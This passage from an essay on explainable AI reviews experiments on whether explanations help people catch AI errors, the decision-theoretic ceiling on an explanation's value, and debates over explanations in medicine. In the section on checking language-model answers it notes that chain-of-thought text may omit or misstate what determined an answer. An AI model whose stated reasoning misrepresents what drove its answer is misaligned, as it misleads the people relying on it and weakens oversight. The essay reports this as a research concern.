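Mishra and colleagues suggest that people couldn't catch more errors because the explanations described how the AI reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. Recent sale prices for similar cars would have been such evidence. This interpretation agrees with Fok and Weld's thesis, but the experiment didn't test it, because no group received evidence of this kind.

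### Putting the evidence beside the answer

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims each, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, gave its certainty as a percentage, and was wrong about half of the claims. Participants could open two source documents next to the verdict, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

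One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. A third group saw text that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Explanations made no significant difference. People used 36% of incorrect verdicts without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32% with an explanation of the certainty.

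Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. People with a full explanation opened fewer documents, perhaps because the explanation already summarised them. Skipping documents saves time if the summary is accurate, but it also removes a chance to notice errors in the summary.

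All the groups had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. Participants could also choose "do more research", which made it easy to be cautious, even about correct verdicts. But a pilot test suggests the documents were important. When Warren and colleagues asked in the pilot whether each claim was true, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit so that participants would pay attention to the verdict. Someone who can easily read the evidence may not need the AI's conclusion, though she may still need the AI to find the documents.

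Evidence has to be easy to reach if it is to help people catch mistakes. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed sources, even though they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. All the links led to good information, so the names of reputable sources may have influenced people more than the contents did. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, the documents opened in the same window and showed no source names.

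Removing the names led some participants to guess how reliable each document was and give more credit to documents with statistics, although a number is no more reliable than its source. People can check an answer against a document and still be wrong if the document is wrong.

### What can be checked in a language model's answer

Suppose a caseworker asks a language model whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit, and it advises her to refuse the claim because his savings are above the £10,000 limit. If the answer quotes the regulation and adds up his three bank accounts, she can look up the regulation and repeat the sum. If it says only that his financial position appears to exceed the relevant threshold, she has no rule or figures to check.

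Each of these checks covers only part of the answer. The regulation may set a limit of £10,000, but another paragraph might exempt money from a compensation payment. The sum may be correct even though one of the accounts belongs to somebody else. The caseworker also has to open the regulation instead of trusting the reference, because language models sometimes cite sources that don't exist.

A programmer can check code by running it on examples whose correct results she knows. Failing a sound test proves that the code has a fault, but passing shows only that it works on those examples. In the maze, by contrast, a legal path proves the answer right and an illegal one proves little. If the language model also wrote the tests, the programmer has to check that they test the right thing.

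A written rationale may make an answer seem well founded without giving the reader anything to check. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation, plausible to a reader, and useful for the reader's purpose. Sun warns that people can find an explanation clear and persuasive even when it doesn't match how the model produced the answer.

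This applies both to reasons that a model writes to justify an answer and to chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that many models now write before answering. These steps are text the model generates, and they may omit or misstate what determined the answer, even though they look like a record of how the model worked. Researchers struggle to establish how often this happens because they cannot simply read the true reasons from the model's internal activity. They use indirect measures of faithfulness, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for testing whether those measures are reliable.

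The experiments on cars and fact-checking don't settle the matter either, because they measured how people responded to the explanations without testing whether the explanations described what had produced the verdicts. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-5.1 argue for its verdicts about cars using the photographs and technical details. Warren and colleagues had a model explain its fact-checking verdict from the documents and made small edits to the text.

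For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important than whether it helps a person verify the answer. A doctor can use last year's radiograph to check a model's diagnosis, however the model reached it. A faithful explanation may not help with this. For example, the weights of a large linear model describe exactly how it works, but nobody could use a long list of them to check a diagnosis.

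Faithfulness matters more when people use the same system repeatedly. A doctor who reads that the aid always compares a scan with the previous one may stop making the comparison herself. If the aid actually ignores earlier scans, she will trust it because of its rationales in the cases where she should be checking.

### Helping without settling the answer

Guo and colleagues' work provides an objection to Fok and Weld's thesis. They prove that an explanation computed from the details of a case and the model's prediction adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has both. If explanations help real people, it is because people don't fully use the information they have. An explanation could therefore improve a decision by helping someone use that information, even if it doesn't directly show whether the answer is right.

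For example, suppose the biopsy aid puts a patient's risk of cancer at 40%, and its heatmap is brightest on a scar. The doctor knows the scar is from an operation, but the aid has no record of it. The heatmap suggests that the aid may have mistaken the scar for a tumour and that the doctor should rely on her own knowledge in this case, although it doesn't show whether the patient has cancer.

Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, so they could reply that the heatmap let her partly verify the answer. But if every clue about whether to believe an answer counts as partial verification, their thesis becomes true by definition. The thesis is more informative as a prediction that explanations help more when people can check answers with less effort and more conclusively. The maze experiments support this prediction. The scar example shows that an explanation can also help in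 ways other than letting people check the answer.

That other way requires more of the explanation. If the doctor discounts the aid's estimate because of the scar, the heatmap has to be faithful, or she may reject a sound estimate that the aid based on a different part of the lung. She also has to know about the operation and see why it matters.

There is little evidence on how often explanations help people catch a system's mistakes. The separate verdicts in the used-car experiment might have warned people when to trust their own judgment, but disagreement between the verdicts did not change their decisions. People were right to ignore it, because the AI was no less accurate when the verdicts disagreed. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would use a warning that did predict mistakes.

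Bansal and colleagues came closer to testing this. In one version of their experiment, participants saw highlights supporting both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. They agreed with the AI less often then, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Knowing when to doubt the AI helps only someone who can then do better than it. The doctor probably can, because she knows about the operation, but the participants had only the text that the AI had already processed.

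## How much could an explanation improve a particular decision?

When doctors decide no better with an explanation than without one, either the explanation failed or there was little room for improvement. An experiment alone isn't enough to tell which. Guo and colleagues, who devised the biopsy example, show how to calculate the room for improvement, which a hospital could do before recruiting any doctors for an experiment. Their method comes from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the facts are uncertain.

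### The parts of a decision task

A decision has a set of possible actions, such as ordering a biopsy or not, and a set of possible states of the world, here disease or no disease. The doctor doesn't know the true state when she chooses. A payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) scores each action *a* in each state *s*, and the prior probability *p*(*s*) is how common each state is. To measure performance on this decision, Guo and colleagues add data that link what the doctor sees to the true state, such as how often patients with a certain kind of radiograph have the disease.

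Imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these probabilities and always picks the action with the highest average payoff. If she sees nothing about the individual patient, she has to treat everyone alike. The best average she can achieve is:

*R*₀ = maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

If she sees each patient's features *x*, meaning everything on record about the case, she can choose separately for each kind of patient:

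*R*ₓ = Σₓ *p*(*x*) maxₐ Σₛ *p*(*s* | *x*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

The difference, *R*ₓ − *R*₀, is the value of information about individual cases. It can't be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the features. Guo and colleagues call it the theoretical value of explanation and use it as an upper limit on how much an explanation could improve performance over the best blanket policy.

### The same patients with different stakes

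Suppose the features sort patients into two groups. The first contains 40% of patients, and their chance of disease is 60%. The second contains the other 60%, and their chance is 10%. Overall, 30% of patients have the disease (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3). As before, a biopsy is worth 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it isn't, and not doing one is worth ε.

If ε is 0.5, then without the features the average payoff is 0.30 when everyone gets a biopsy and 0.50 when no one does, so the best blanket policy is to do none. With the features, the ideal reasoner orders biopsies only for the high-risk group, and the average payoff is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54. The features therefore raise the best average payoff by 0.04.

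| Payoff for no biopsy (ε) | Best policy without features | Average payoff | Best policy with features | Average payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Biopsy everyone | 0.30 | Biopsy everyone | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Biopsy everyone | 0.30 | Biopsy the high-risk group | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | Either | 0.30 | Biopsy the high-risk group | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | Biopsy nobody | 0.50 | Biopsy the high-risk group | 0.54 | 0.04 |
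| 0.65 | Biopsy nobody | 0.65 | Biopsy nobody | 0.65 | 0 |

Every row has the same patients and model but different stakes. ε is higher when the biopsy is more dangerous or the disease is slower. When ε is 0.65, even a 60% chance of disease doesn't justify a biopsy, and when it is 0.05, even a 10% chance does, so information that only separates these two groups can't improve the decision in either case. The features are worth most when ε equals the average risk of 30%, because biopsying everyone and biopsying no one are then equally good.

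The researchers' choice of payoffs can therefore determine whether a study of explanations is worth running. In an earlier version of their paper, Guo and colleagues scored a successful biopsy at 0, an unnecessary one at −100 and every patient without a biopsy at −10. With those scores, a biopsy is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 90%. No patient in this example would meet that threshold, so the features would be worth nothing.

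### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from a heatmap

An ideal reasoner who has the radiograph and the model's prediction gains nothing from a heatmap, because she could calculate it from them herself. Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If one piece of information can be produced from another without observing the true state, the first can't support better decisions than the second. Economists call the first a "garbling" of the second. The heatmap is a garbling of the radiograph and the prediction because the method that draws it uses only those two, with no further data about the patient's tissue.

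The model's prediction also contains no information beyond the features, so the biopsy aid would not help an ideal reasoner who has the radiograph. No real doctor reasons ideally, and the ideal reasoner serves only as a standard of comparison.

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner who might benefit from an explanation. One forms less accurate beliefs than the features allow, perhaps because radiographs are hard to read. A heatmap could make the relevant part of the image easier to use. The other has accurate beliefs but doesn't act on them reliably, like a doctor at the end of a night shift. If the heatmap fits what she knows about the disease, she can accept the aid's recommendation without working through the whole decision again.

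Both benefits depend on the explanation being easier to use than the features. Researchers usually assume this without saying so, and Guo and colleagues want anyone who proposes a new method to state how they expect people to use it. They also describe a person whom a heatmap can't help because she doesn't know how radiographs relate to disease or how often the aid is right. She needs direct information about the state, such as the probability that the aid's answer is correct. In her case, they accept Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability.

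As Hullman points out in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*, the task limits how much an explanation could improve a decision. Replacing one heatmap method with another doesn't raise that limit, but adding information does. For example, if the model's features don't include last year's radiograph, showing it to the doctor could improve the decision even if the doctor already reasoned ideally.

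An explanation can improve someone's decisions by more than the ceiling, because the ceiling measures the gain over the best blanket policy and real people can start below that. With ε at 0.65, a doctor who orders biopsies for the high-risk group averages 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.63. An explanation that discouraged her from ordering any would raise this to 0.65, although the ceiling is zero. A one-line instruction not to do biopsies would achieve the same.

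### Three values of an explanation

A doctor may already know much of what she could learn from the features. Guo and colleagues therefore ask whether the task contains useful information, whether people already use it, and whether an explanation improves their decisions in practice.

We can compare the answers using 100 patients from the example, with ε at 0.2. Among them, 24 of the 40 high-risk patients and 6 of the 60 low-risk patients have the disease. Suppose a doctor working alone would order biopsies for 35 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk ones, and can't tell who is ill within each group. She would find 21 + 1 = 22 cases. The 55 patients without a biopsy would add 55 × 0.2 = 11 to her total payoff, so her average payoff per patient would be (22 + 11) / 100 = 0.33.

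The second value, the potential complementary value, is the difference between the average results of two ideal reasoners. One sees only the doctor's judgments, and its best option is to follow them, which averages 0.33. The other also sees the features and averages 0.36. The difference, 0.03, is the most that the features could add to what the doctor already knows.

The third value, behavioural value, comes from an experiment. Suppose doctors who see only the aid's prediction average 0.34, and doctors who also see a heatmap average 0.35. The heatmap's behavioural value is the difference, 0.01.

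| Value | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Best with features, against best blanket policy | 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06 |
| Complementary | Best with features and the doctor's judgment, against best with her judgment alone | 0.36 − 0.33 = 0.03 |
| Behavioural | Doctors with the heatmap, against doctors without it | 0.35 − 0.34 = 0.01 |

Doctors with the aid were only 0.02 below the best possible result, so the heatmap's gain of 0.01 was half of the improvement still available. Whether it was worth the trouble is a separate question. The gain would amount to one more correct diagnosis per 100 patients, and if the two groups of doctors saw different patients, a conventional experiment would need roughly 20,000 decisions in each group to detect it reliably. A hospital that had calculated the first two values would know this in advance.

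The behavioural value can also be negative if the heatmap misleads people, but the first two values can't, because an ideal reasoner is never worse off for knowing more.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference between the first two values with house prices. An estate agent estimates a house's sale price from its year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material, with help from a model that scores its condition. For an ideal reasoner, those features would reduce the average error by 24.2 percentage points compared with knowing only the general spread of prices. If the reasoner also had a person's estimate of the price, the features would reduce the error by only nine percentage points, because the person's estimates already contained much of the same information.

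The theoretical value assumes that the person has no relevant information outside the features. A doctor who has heard a patient describe his symptoms does have such information, so she could make a better decision than an ideal reasoner who has only the file. The complementary value accounts for this better because it includes her judgment and whatever private knowledge went into it.

### Fake hotel reviews and random highlights

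Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, chose a task with much room for improvement. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tell genuine TripAdvisor hotel reviews from fakes written by other crowdworkers. A linear model that used only the words in the reviews was right about 87% of the time.

Each participant judged whether 20 reviews were genuine or fake and earned a bonus for every right answer. Each group had 80 people. Some saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words the model weighted most heavily, without showing which answer each word supported. Others saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data.

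| What participants saw beside the review | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's answer | 61.9% |
| The model's answer and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The model's answer and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The model's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The results allow a rough estimate of both values. Half of the reviews were fake, so giving every review the same label scores 50%. The model scored 87% using only the text, so an ideal reasoner with the same text could score at least that, and the theoretical value is at least 0.37. People working alone did barely better than chance, so their judgments contained almost none of this information, and the complementary value was nearly as large.

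Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 and similar reviews raised it by 0.08, compared with showing only the model's answer. One group saw heatmaps that highlighted words at random, and these raised accuracy by 0.07.

Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model. They must have helped by making people more willing to accept the model's answer, which improved their accuracy because the model was right 87% of the time and people were guessing. Participants agreed with the model on 73.4% of reviews when they saw random heatmaps and on 78.7% when they saw real ones.

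A calculation suggests that the real heatmaps worked in much the same way. If the model is right with probability *q*, someone who accepts its answer in a share *t* of cases, whether or not it is right, will score *tq* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*). With *t* at 0.787 and *q* at 0.87, that is 71.2%. People with real heatmaps scored 72.5%, so only about one percentage point can be credited to their telling right answers from wrong ones. They agreed with the model slightly more often when it was right, but Lai and Tan found that this difference was not statistically significant.

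Lai and Tan are more hopeful, taking the higher agreement with real heatmaps than with random ones as a sign that people got something useful from the model's weights. Perhaps they did, but a heatmap that shades relevant-looking words may just be more persuasive than one that shades "the" and "was". Even telling participants that the model was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin flip, made them follow it more than telling them nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

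If heatmaps work mainly by persuasion, their benefit depends on how often the model is right. According to the formula, each rise of ten percentage points in *t* adds 7.4 points to accuracy when the model is right 87% of the time, adds nothing when it is right half the time, and subtracts two points when it is right 40% of the time. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an experiment with a smaller gap between people, who were right 63% of the time on their own, and the AI, which was right 75% of the time. Explanations did not improve accuracy significantly and, if anything, seemed to lower it. The paper attributes Lai and Tan's result to people indiscriminately trusting a machine more when it was much better than they were.

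A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't show that an explanation informed anyone. Without the random heatmaps, researchers would have credited the real ones with the full 0.10, although at most 0.03 can have come from highlighting the right words. Researchers need this kind of comparison to find out whether an explanation will still help with a different model.

### A task with little left to gain

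The other experiment Guo and colleagues reanalysed was Bansal and colleagues' study of positive and negative reviews, where explanations had almost no effect. The complementary value was low, so anyone who had calculated it beforehand would have expected this.

This is encouraging for the method, but Guo and colleagues made the calculation after the results were public. Two experiments are also too few to judge how well the method predicts, especially since most of the larger effect also appeared with random highlights. A better test would be to calculate the complementary value for a dozen new tasks, publish the figures and then run the experiments.

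### Auditing a model

An auditor judges a whole model, so the unknown state is a fact about the model and the action is to flag it or pass it. In a small example, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones, then gave each test prompt to one of the two at random. The auditor sees the prompt and the model's response, and has to say whether the model is the one trained on toxic comments. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

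The explanations described features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model's internal activity. For each feature, another language model, Qwen3-14B, described in a sentence or two what texts that activated the feature had in common. The auditor saw between one and five of these descriptions, which helped the auditor identify the model trained on toxic comments.

Qwen3-14B, not a person, made the "human" judgments, answering yes or no for each text. It had also written the descriptions, so they may have suited it better than they would suit a person. Only the instructions for the version with descriptions began by telling Qwen that it was a security analyst investigating a possibly harmful model, and that sentence alone could have changed its answers. The demonstration shows how to set up an audit as a decision task, but it provides little evidence about whether these explanations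 would help an auditor.

The proof about ideal reasoners may not apply to audits either. It covers explanations computed from information the reasoner already has, but an auditor who sees only a prompt and a reply doesn't have the model's internal activity. If that activity differs between the toxic model and the harmless one, a description of it gives her new evidence about which is toxic. Even an ideal auditor could then benefit from the explanation, unlike the ideal doctor with her heatmap.

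How much descriptions of a model's internal features help an auditor depends on what other evidence she can get. In the demonstration she judges from a single text, but a real auditor can usually ask a model for as many texts as she likes. Suppose she correctly identifies the toxic model from one text only 60% of the time. If her errors are independent, the majority verdict over 101 texts will be right about 98% of the time, and the descriptions could barely improve her accuracy. They would help more if the fault rarely showed in the model's output, for instance only in reply to an unusual request.

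The payoffs need to be chosen as carefully here as in the biopsy example. Scoring every right answer equally assumes that passing a toxic model is no worse than flagging a harmless one. The purpose of the audit might also call for a different action. Guo and colleagues suggest a version in which the auditor names the fault in the training data. Hullman suggests one in which the score depends on whether a repair based on the auditor's findings makes the model less toxic. An explanation could do well on the first version and badly on the second.

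### Where the calculation becomes difficult

Researchers can calculate any of these values only if they know the true state in a large set of past cases. This is hard even in medicine. For a demonstration with real chest radiographs, Guo and colleagues needed a disease they could confirm without a biopsy. They chose cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from two blood tests, and they inferred the doctors' decisions by applying rules to the findings in radiology reports. For some decisions, past cases are a poor guide even when the records are complete. An investor choosing a start-up that might transform its industry can't learn much from how ordinary companies did.

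The payoffs may also be uncertain. Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently for younger and older patients. They suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold at which the decision might change and taking the lowest result. This requires limits on the payoffs but not their exact values. In the biopsy example, if the hospital knows only that ε lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the features are worth at least 0.06. If it can't rule out an ε of 0.65, the guaranteed value is zero.

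No two images, such as radiographs, or long texts are identical, so an ideal reasoner could memorise the outcome of each past case and appear perfect. Guo and colleagues prevent this by grouping similar cases and treating each group as a single signal. They choose the grouping that makes the features most valuable while keeping performance on two halves of the data nearly equal.

Grouping throws away details that a real doctor can see, so she might do better than the supposed ceiling. To keep the ceiling valid, Guo and colleagues say that the participants in the experiment, the model and the explanation method should all work from the grouped information. But looking at a composite of 50 radiographs is not a doctor's normal task. Researchers therefore have to choose between a strict ceiling for an artificial task and an approximate one for the real task. The approximate ceiling seems more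 useful for a decision aid that a hospital means to use.

Some reasons for explaining a decision are hard to score. In a comment on Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, one reader imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Her decision would look worse on a measure of regret, but the reader thinks she should still have the explanation, because the measure omits some of her values. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have defined the decision wrongly.

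A radiologist who is responsible for her decisions may refuse to use an aid that she can't review, so an explanation could improve care by persuading her to use it. The framework can account for this if the action is whether to adopt the aid and the payoff includes the benefit to patients. Respect is harder to include. A hospital could assign a number to treating a patient as someone entitled to reasons, but it would be basing that number on a moral judgment it had already made, and no data on past patients could show whether the judgment was right.

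## What do doctors, fraud analysts and caseworkers need from a system that advises them?

Unlike the crowdworkers who judged hotel reviews, professionals can usually draw on information that the system lacks. A fraud analyst can pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague who contacts the customer, and a caseworker hears what a caller says about a child. Professionals also handle one case after another, with little time for each.

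An explanation is useful to doctors, fraud analysts and caseworkers if it helps them combine the system's advice with what they already know, and if it is worth the time it takes to read. People disagree about whether doctors need such explanations at all.

### Accuracy or reasons

Some argue that a doctor may act on advice from a system that has proved accurate, even if nobody can explain the advice. The philosopher Alex London points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. Aspirin is a common example, and sailors ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy long before anyone knew why it worked.

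In *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) develop this position by separating today's patient from future ones. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit wants to place her patient in the right group and treat him accordingly. If an aid groups patients more accurately than any other tool she has, she is justified in using it. Explanations matter more for future patients, because researchers who understand the causes of a disease can build models that don't depend on accidental clues such as a hospital's metal marker.

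They also describe an explanation that misled doctors. Dopamine makes the kidneys produce more urine, so doctors used to give it to prevent acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They stopped using it for this purpose after randomised trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths.

Pierce and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, but many opaque models change as they receive new data, so last year's accuracy figure may not apply to the current model.

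*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) argues that doctors need reasons they can discuss with patients. Gerdes borrows a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an accurate but opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can't say why this is better than the alternatives, so they can't weigh it together and she can't give informed consent.

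The two arguments concern decisions with different purposes. Pierce and colleagues are mostly thinking of a doctor who must classify a patient and act, while Gerdes is thinking of a doctor and patient who must choose between options that would affect the patient's life in very different ways. Both arguments can be right about their own case, and each side concedes part of the other's point. Pierce and colleagues accept that accuracy across a group can't reveal an error about one patient. Gerdes wants hospitals to validate a system in real clinical use before relying on it. Gerdes also accepts that low-risk tasks need less explanation, such as the scoring of knee arthritis by an opaque model at a Copenhagen hospital to help prioritise patients referred for MRI scans.

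The patient in the breast cancer case needs to know how each treatment would affect her chances of survival, how good the evidence is, and whether the ranking took account of what she cares about. A list of the model's most influential inputs wouldn't give her any of this, so the case doesn't show that she needs an explanation of the model. It better supports giving reasons for the treatment than giving the approximate, after-the-fact explanations of the model that Gerdes recommends.

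Even a doctor who only wants accuracy needs to know exactly what the system predicts. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of models that predict acute kidney injury, which found 44 definitions of the condition. Most of the models claimed to follow the same international standard, but many ignored urine output, the sign in that standard that best predicts patients' outcomes. Even the phrase "during 12 hours" could mean in each hour or in total over the period. Unless the developers say which definition they used, a doctor who sees a warning of kidney injury can't tell how serious a condition the model has predicted or what to do about it.

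The ethicist Melissa McCradden and the lawyer Ian Stedman take a position between the two sides. In the University of Adelaide's *Assessing what makes a reasonable decision with AI*, they say it is a mistake, for now, to require an explanation for every prediction, partly because explanations may lead doctors to follow wrong advice. They expect doctors to treat a prediction as one piece of evidence among several, which is reasonable only if doctors can tell how much weight to give it. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help doctors judge this.

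### Doctors and a biased model

The largest of these experiments is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023). It recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, 457 of whom completed at least one case. Each case described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

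The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from there, in percentage points.

| What clinicians saw | Standard model | Biased model |
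|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction and explanation | +4.4 | −9.1 |

Explanations restored an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost because of the biased model. The 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have had no effect. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have made up less than two-thirds of the loss.

The explanations showed the bias clearly. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they revealed that the model was attending to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who saw a highlighted bone had to realise that it was irrelevant to pneumonia, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and make the diagnosis herself. The experiment can't show which of these steps failed.

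The results also allow a rough estimate of how much bias would make such a system harmful. If a share *b* of patients received biased predictions, showing clinicians the predictions alone would change their accuracy by 2.9(1 − *b*) − 11.3*b* percentage points, which is negative when *b* is above about 20%. With explanations, the threshold is about 33%, though the difference may be due to chance. A hospital would want to know either threshold, but it can't work out its own value of *b* from explanations of individual cases, so it would have to test the model on different groups of its patients.

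These were written cases, so clinicians couldn't go back and check the patient when a prediction looked odd. The Hospitalist reported that the two cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline. The order could not have biased the comparison between clinicians who saw explanations and those who didn't.

In smaller studies, too, the AI's prediction improved accuracy more than the explanation did. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The additional gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they assessed (15.7%) to be at low risk of bias.

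*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* appears to be an exception, but its experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Any explanation that made people more likely to accept the advice would therefore have improved their accuracy.

### Negotiating over sepsis

Doctors eventually learn whether a diagnosis was right, but for many treatments nobody ever finds out what the best choice would have been. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied such a case with 24 intensive care clinicians: the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and they often disagree about how much of each to give.

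The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, a research model trained on the records of 18,143 patients. Every four hours, it sorts a patient's condition into one of 750 states. It then recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, choosing the one it estimates will give a patient in that state the best chance of survival.

Each participant decided how to treat four patients from real records while thinking aloud. Sivaraman and colleagues chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done. Participants had no AI for the first patient. For the second they saw a written recommendation, and for the third they also saw the five measurements that most influenced which state the model assigned to the patient. For the fourth they saw five possible treatments, with the model's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it.

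Participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the measurements that influenced it than when it came alone. But they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they saw no recommendation. Explanations also seemed to make the cases feel harder. One doctor had assumed that the advice depended on the pressure in a large vein, and spent time working out why the chart showed a kidney measurement instead.

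The recordings show that counting only acceptances and rejections is misleading because it misses most of the variation in how participants used the AI's advice. Seven participants made all their decisions without the AI's help. Three either followed it completely or set it aside, depending on how sure they were, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. The other 12 negotiated with the advice. They might give the recommended fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or try fluids first and reconsider the vasopressor in two hours.

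Many of their objections were about things the explanation didn't cover. Eleven of the 24 wanted to examine the patient, for instance by using ultrasound or raising the legs to see whether blood pressure responded. Several wanted to know how ill the patient looked. They also distrusted the model's doses. A doctor compared one of its standard amounts of fluid, 75 ml over four hours, to "sprinkling water on her".

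The charts could hardly have resolved these objections. The chart of influential measurements showed only why the model had put the patient in a particular state, not why that state called for vasopressors. One participant rejected the advice because they couldn't see how a low kidney measurement led to it. A fuller explanation might have worked better, but it couldn't have included the results of an examination that nobody had performed.

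This study was small, and the participants all saw the four versions in the same order, so they had more practice with the AI by the time they saw the explanations. They also couldn't examine the patients. Their accounts of what they would do at the bedside are plausible, but the study didn't observe them doing it.

When doctors accept only part of a system's advice, it is also harder to argue that accuracy is enough. Suppose a hospital shows in a trial that patients do well when doctors have the AI Clinician's advice. If most doctors accept half of each recommendation and postpone the rest, the trial has tested a mixture of the model's policy and their own, and doctors elsewhere may mix the two differently. Several participants wanted evidence from a trial before they would trust the system, but a trial can't show much about the system's advice if the doctors in it don't follow that advice.

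### What systems in use show, and what US law asks of them

Sivaraman and colleagues note that clinicians have accepted some early-warning systems for sepsis, including Sepsis Watch and TREWS. These systems identify patients who may be deteriorating and leave treatment decisions to the clinician. Developers can check the warnings against patients' outcomes. The warnings help staff decide whom to see first, and clinicians can ignore any they doubt.

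A newer design checks the clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied a language-model tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool reads the notes a clinician writes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician may open the comments behind a yellow signal and must read those behind a red one. The study covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed records from the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. The study didn't compare the signals with and without comments, so its results support the tool as a whole but can't show what the comments contributed.

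In the United States, a professional's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the law treats the software as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises professionals escapes device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
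- It supports a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

The biopsy aid would count as a device however good its explanations were, because it analyses a radiograph. A program might not count as one if it suggested an antibiotic and showed the guideline and test results behind the suggestion.

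The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described in its September 2022 guidance what a professional needs to review software's recommendations independently. The list includes the intended patients, the inputs, the data used to develop the software, a plain account of its logic and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unusual data in each case. In January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Independent review remains a condition because it is part of the statute.

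This kind of explanation covers more than a heatmap does. Most of the list concerns the system as a whole and the quality of its inputs, and much of it would help a doctor decide whether the advice applies to her patient. But the condition concerns what a professional is able to review, and a doctor with ten minutes per patient may never open the page that describes the validation study.

### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

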